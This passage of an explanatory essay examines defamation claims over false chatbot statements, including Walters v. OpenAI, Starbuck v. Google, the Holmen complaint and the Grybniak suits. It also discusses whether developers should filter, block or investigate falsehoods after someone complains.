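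Fine-tuning is an awkward way to correct an error about a private person. To teach the model Holmen's true biography, OpenAI would have to train it on details that he may not want strangers to know. Training it to decline questions about him would avoid that, but OpenAI would have to check that the model also declined when users described him without naming him. It would also have to repeat the work for later models.

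Deleting data may not help either, since there may be no false document about Holmen to delete. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) describes a separate complaint, from someone who wanted a copy of their personal data. OpenAI said that its training data is unstructured and has no index by person. It said it could search for a verified identifier such as an email address, but this would not find every mention of someone.

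OpenAI found no instance of that person's email address. It promised to filter their verified personal data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account. Filtering affects only later models, which may still invent an answer. The regulator treated the complaint as resolved after the person did not reply to its last message. It did not rule on whether filtering is an adequate remedy for a false statement.

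noyb argued that Norway's regulator should handle Holmen's complaint because OpenAI's Irish office mainly did sales work, but the Irish regulator had become the lead authority by June 2025. noyb's case page (2025) still listed the complaint as pending in November 2026, 20 months after filing.

### What the courts have said

The first detailed ruling, *Walters v. OpenAI*, came from a Georgia court in May 2025. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun rights group. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), ChatGPT correctly summarised the parts of the lawsuit that Riehl pasted in. He then started a new conversation and gave it only a link. ChatGPT first replied that it couldn't open links, but later produced a summary in which the group accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. The real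 lawsuit was against Washington's attorney general.

The court decided for OpenAI on three separate grounds. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. He had seen repeated warnings about errors, knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things, and did not believe the answer. Second, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. Third, he admitted that the answer had done him no harm.

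On fault, OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors and that a developer cannot feasibly monitor the accuracy of answers as the model writes them. Walters offered no evidence to rebut this. He argued that releasing a model known to make mistakes was negligent in itself, but the court rejected this because it would make a developer liable for every error, however careful the developer had been.

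In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Eric Goldman says the case was too weak to offer much guidance. He adds that judging OpenAI by industry practice favors the company, which largely sets that practice, and could put smaller developers at a disadvantage. The ruling also does not settle what a developer must do after a complaint. Walters did not tell OpenAI about the error before suing, and there was no evidence that ChatGPT ever repeated it.

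Notice is central to Starbuck's second case. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), the Delaware judge Meghan Adams refused in July to dismiss his claim that Google's AI had defamed him in 22 statements. Google's legal department had received two letters from him before the first of these statements. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) describes the case as being about Google's early chatbot, Bard, but the 22 statements date from August to October 2025, well after Google had merged Bard into Gemini.

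At this stage, a Delaware court accepts the plaintiff's factual claims and asks only whether the case could conceivably succeed, so the decision does not find Google liable or Starbuck's allegations true. For the same reason, Adams allowed Starbuck to rely on Google AI's statements that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had engineered it to be biased against him. Neither statement is good evidence of what happened, because a chatbot can invent facts about itself as easily as about Starbuck.

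Google argued that its disclaimers defeated the claim, as OpenAI's had in *Walters*, the Georgia case. Adams left that question for later because she had no evidence of which warnings users saw. She said *Walters* was different because the court had decided it after both sides had gathered evidence. She also had not seen Starbuck's letters, so she did not know which false claims they listed. Starbuck will eventually have to prove that the people responsible at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded the risk that they were.

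Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, writes that a claimant in England and Wales would have to show serious harm, which is difficult if the only reader did not believe the statement. Who counts as the publisher of a chatbot's answer is also unsettled. Tedone doubts that disclaimers will remain effective as people come to trust AI more. Milo and Wheeler say that disclaimers do not excuse defamatory speech under South African law. They expect developers there to have a duty to act reasonably once someone notifies them, though they know of no decided case.

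### When the error is a few words

In June 2026, the businessman Sergii Grybniak sued Google and X over AI answers about his dispute with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* counts these as the eighth and ninth such claims in American courts. Unlike most of the others, they involve answers that summarised a real case and allegedly overstated its result.

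The SEC had accused Grybniak of fraud and of selling unregistered securities. A judge ruled against him on registration but found that the fraud allegations involved disputed facts. Grybniak then settled for $100,000 without admitting or denying the allegations. One of the AI answers stated that he had committed securities fraud according to the SEC "and a federal court ruling".

| Statement | Does the record support it? |
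|---|---|
| The SEC accused Grybniak of fraud | Yes |
| A court found that he had sold unregistered securities | Yes |
| A court found that he had committed fraud | No |

Banning the phrase "securities fraud" near his name would remove the first statement as well as the third. A check for shared words would also work poorly, because nearly every word of the false statement appears in the real documents. The software would have to identify who said what, and distinguish accusations from findings and settlements from admissions.

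Adding a short, verified account of the outcome to the prompt might help, but retrieving the documents would not be enough. Grybniak says the errors continued after he told both companies about them, but a developer would first have had to read the court records to see which part was right.

### Should a developer block a falsehood after a complaint?

The case for a duty to act is strongest when the complaint is specific and easy to verify. OpenAI's expert in *Walters* described the difficulty of checking every possible statement, but after a complaint the developer can look for one accusation against one person. Hood's case suggests that a company can install at least a crude block within weeks. A law firm advises on Mondaq that legal claims are stronger when a chatbot repeats an error after the company was notified and failed to correct it.

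An automatic duty to block could suppress true statements, because some complaints will be false. Someone with a real conviction, for example, could demand that mentions of it be blocked. Techdirt sees the name filters as a way to avoid nuisance legal threats, and if threats work, people with lawyers will find it easiest to suppress true criticism. Blocking one false claim also wouldn't stop different ones. Of the 22 statements in Starbuck's suit against Google, only four repeat the claim about the Capitol riot. Others accuse him of sexual assault, of falsely claiming military service and of shooting a man in the leg.

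A duty to investigate promptly and stop claims found to be false therefore seems easier to defend than a duty to block a name. A developer could have a second model compare each answer that mentions the person with a verified correction, which would need enough detail to distinguish the person from others with the same name. Thaker and colleagues' experiment with invented authors suggests that a capable model can recognise answers about listed people. Recognising a particular accusation in any wording is harder, and these cases do not show whether a model can do it.

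To block new accusations, the developer would need a broader rule, such as withholding any claim of wrongdoing about that person unless a reliable source supports it. The developer would have to apply either check to voice as well as text, and to the programming interface as well as its own apps, and test again whenever it changed the model. Meta released Llama 3.2 about seven weeks after Starbuck's first letter, and he alleges that Meta AI was still repeating the riot claim in December.
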